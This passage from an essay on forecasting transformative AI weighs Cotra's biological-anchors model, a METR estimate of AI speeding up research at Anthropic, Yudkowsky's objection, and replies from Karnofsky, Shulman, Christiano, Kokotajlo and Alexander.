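We can use the same rate to put recent models on Cotra's scale. Tripling every year for five years gives a factor of 243, so Grok 4's 2025 training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor and 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

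### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now contributes to this progress. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

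METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

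Even so, an acceleration of this size would bring the forecast forward by several years. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2026 and about 114-fold a year (10.7 × 10.7) afterwards, it would reach 10^35 FLOP in 2029 instead of 2032, and 10^41 in 2032 instead of 2037. This is a fast scenario, because if the computation in training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 32-fold a year, near the top of the widest range that researchers have measured.

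Natural selection had no equivalent of this. Genomes can become better at evolving, but an intelligent ape cannot redesign its offspring's brain or test a new design within hours. Evolution's past pace is therefore a poor guide to how long the rest of the labs' search will take, even if the labs' methods were once about as efficient as evolution's.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation is as useless as comparing watts, and that better growth rates cannot fix this kind of forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

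He also argues that anyone could have predicted that evolution's total was too high. Its appeal was that a researcher could rerun evolution without knowing how to design a mind. But knowledge accumulates, so somebody was likely to find a method that needed less computation long before anyone had enough to rerun evolution. He suggests that people who insist on using biology imagine the requirement moving over time from what evolution used towards what a single brain uses. In his view, the discovery of gradient descent had already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude.

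Yudkowsky tested Cotra's efficiency assumption by applying it to the past. If the computation needed for a task halves every two or three years, researchers using only methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation. With methods from 2006, they could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computation as it used. Yudkowsky found this implausible. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 77-fold efficiency gain from transformers alone, which supports him on GPT-2. But this is stronger evidence against the rate Cotra chose than against using a rate at all.

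Yudkowsky himself raises a weak point in the objection, which is that a figure that is predictably too high is at least informative as an upper bound. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this, but separates two claims. He thinks we can learn very little about dates from the biological estimate, and he thinks for separate reasons that the forecast dates are too late. He also doubts that the figure is an upper bound, because the method might never work, however much computation it had. He expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3 to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

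Later models went far beyond that with the same basic design. But labs also added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so Yudkowsky could reply that they succeeded by changing the method.

### The replies

Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms. He thinks labs almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way Cotra modeled it, and that computation is probably not the only obstacle. He uses the anchors to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Cotra's projections imply that by 2060 labs could afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

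Bounds like this are less useful for early dates, because less computation than the bound may be enough. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%. Many forecasters now put it above 50%.

Carl Shulman defended the focus on computation in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that a forecast should include computation, research labour and time, but that computation deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Recent figures fit his argument. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the field's research and engineering staff at about 23% a year, while training compute grows fivefold each year.

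Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms. No amount of computation would make ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that followed simple scripts, as good as GPT-3.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano described a comparison of chess programs that partly supports both sides. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important. But for reaching the 2015 standard of play, software looks more important, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer. Shulman's approach is therefore safest for forecasts over a few years, when labs can still improve their existing methods by adding computation.

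Kokotajlo replied by going through Cotra's spreadsheet and changing each number to the one he believed, which gave a median of about 2030. A critic asked what the model was for if it could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suggested that people were choosing numbers to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. His result shows that in 2020 the procedure could give an early date, but this was mostly due to the numbers he put in. He has also said he would put little weight on the anchors based on a brain-sized network.

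### Who was right

In the debate of late 2025, Yudkowsky said his criticism had clearly proved correct. Others replied that his predictions were not obviously better than Cotra's. In 2017, he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that human-level AI would take surprisingly long. He was right in his essay that 2050 was too late, but he gave no date of his own to compare with Cotra's.

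Alexander's review restarted the argument in 2026. He credited Cotra with seeing that progress would be smooth and measurable, and noted that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. The biggest exception was the discovery in 2024 that models do better when they compute for longer before answering, but he considered it too small to explain the error.

One critic replied that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because labs had found a new way to turn computation into ability. A commenter disagreed, arguing that long reasoning cannot replace larger training runs because it soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. Alexander has the stronger case on the date, since faster growth in effective compute is enough to explain most of the error, but the critic is right that Cotra's model did not allow for such a change.

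The critic also objected to averaging the anchors. In a rough estimate with five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This cancellation doesn't help if one of the factors has no connection to the answer, and the critic thought the computation performed by nematodes was an obvious example. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a forecaster who keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days gets almost the same date. This protects Cotra's median, but also means the comparison with evolution contributed very little to it.
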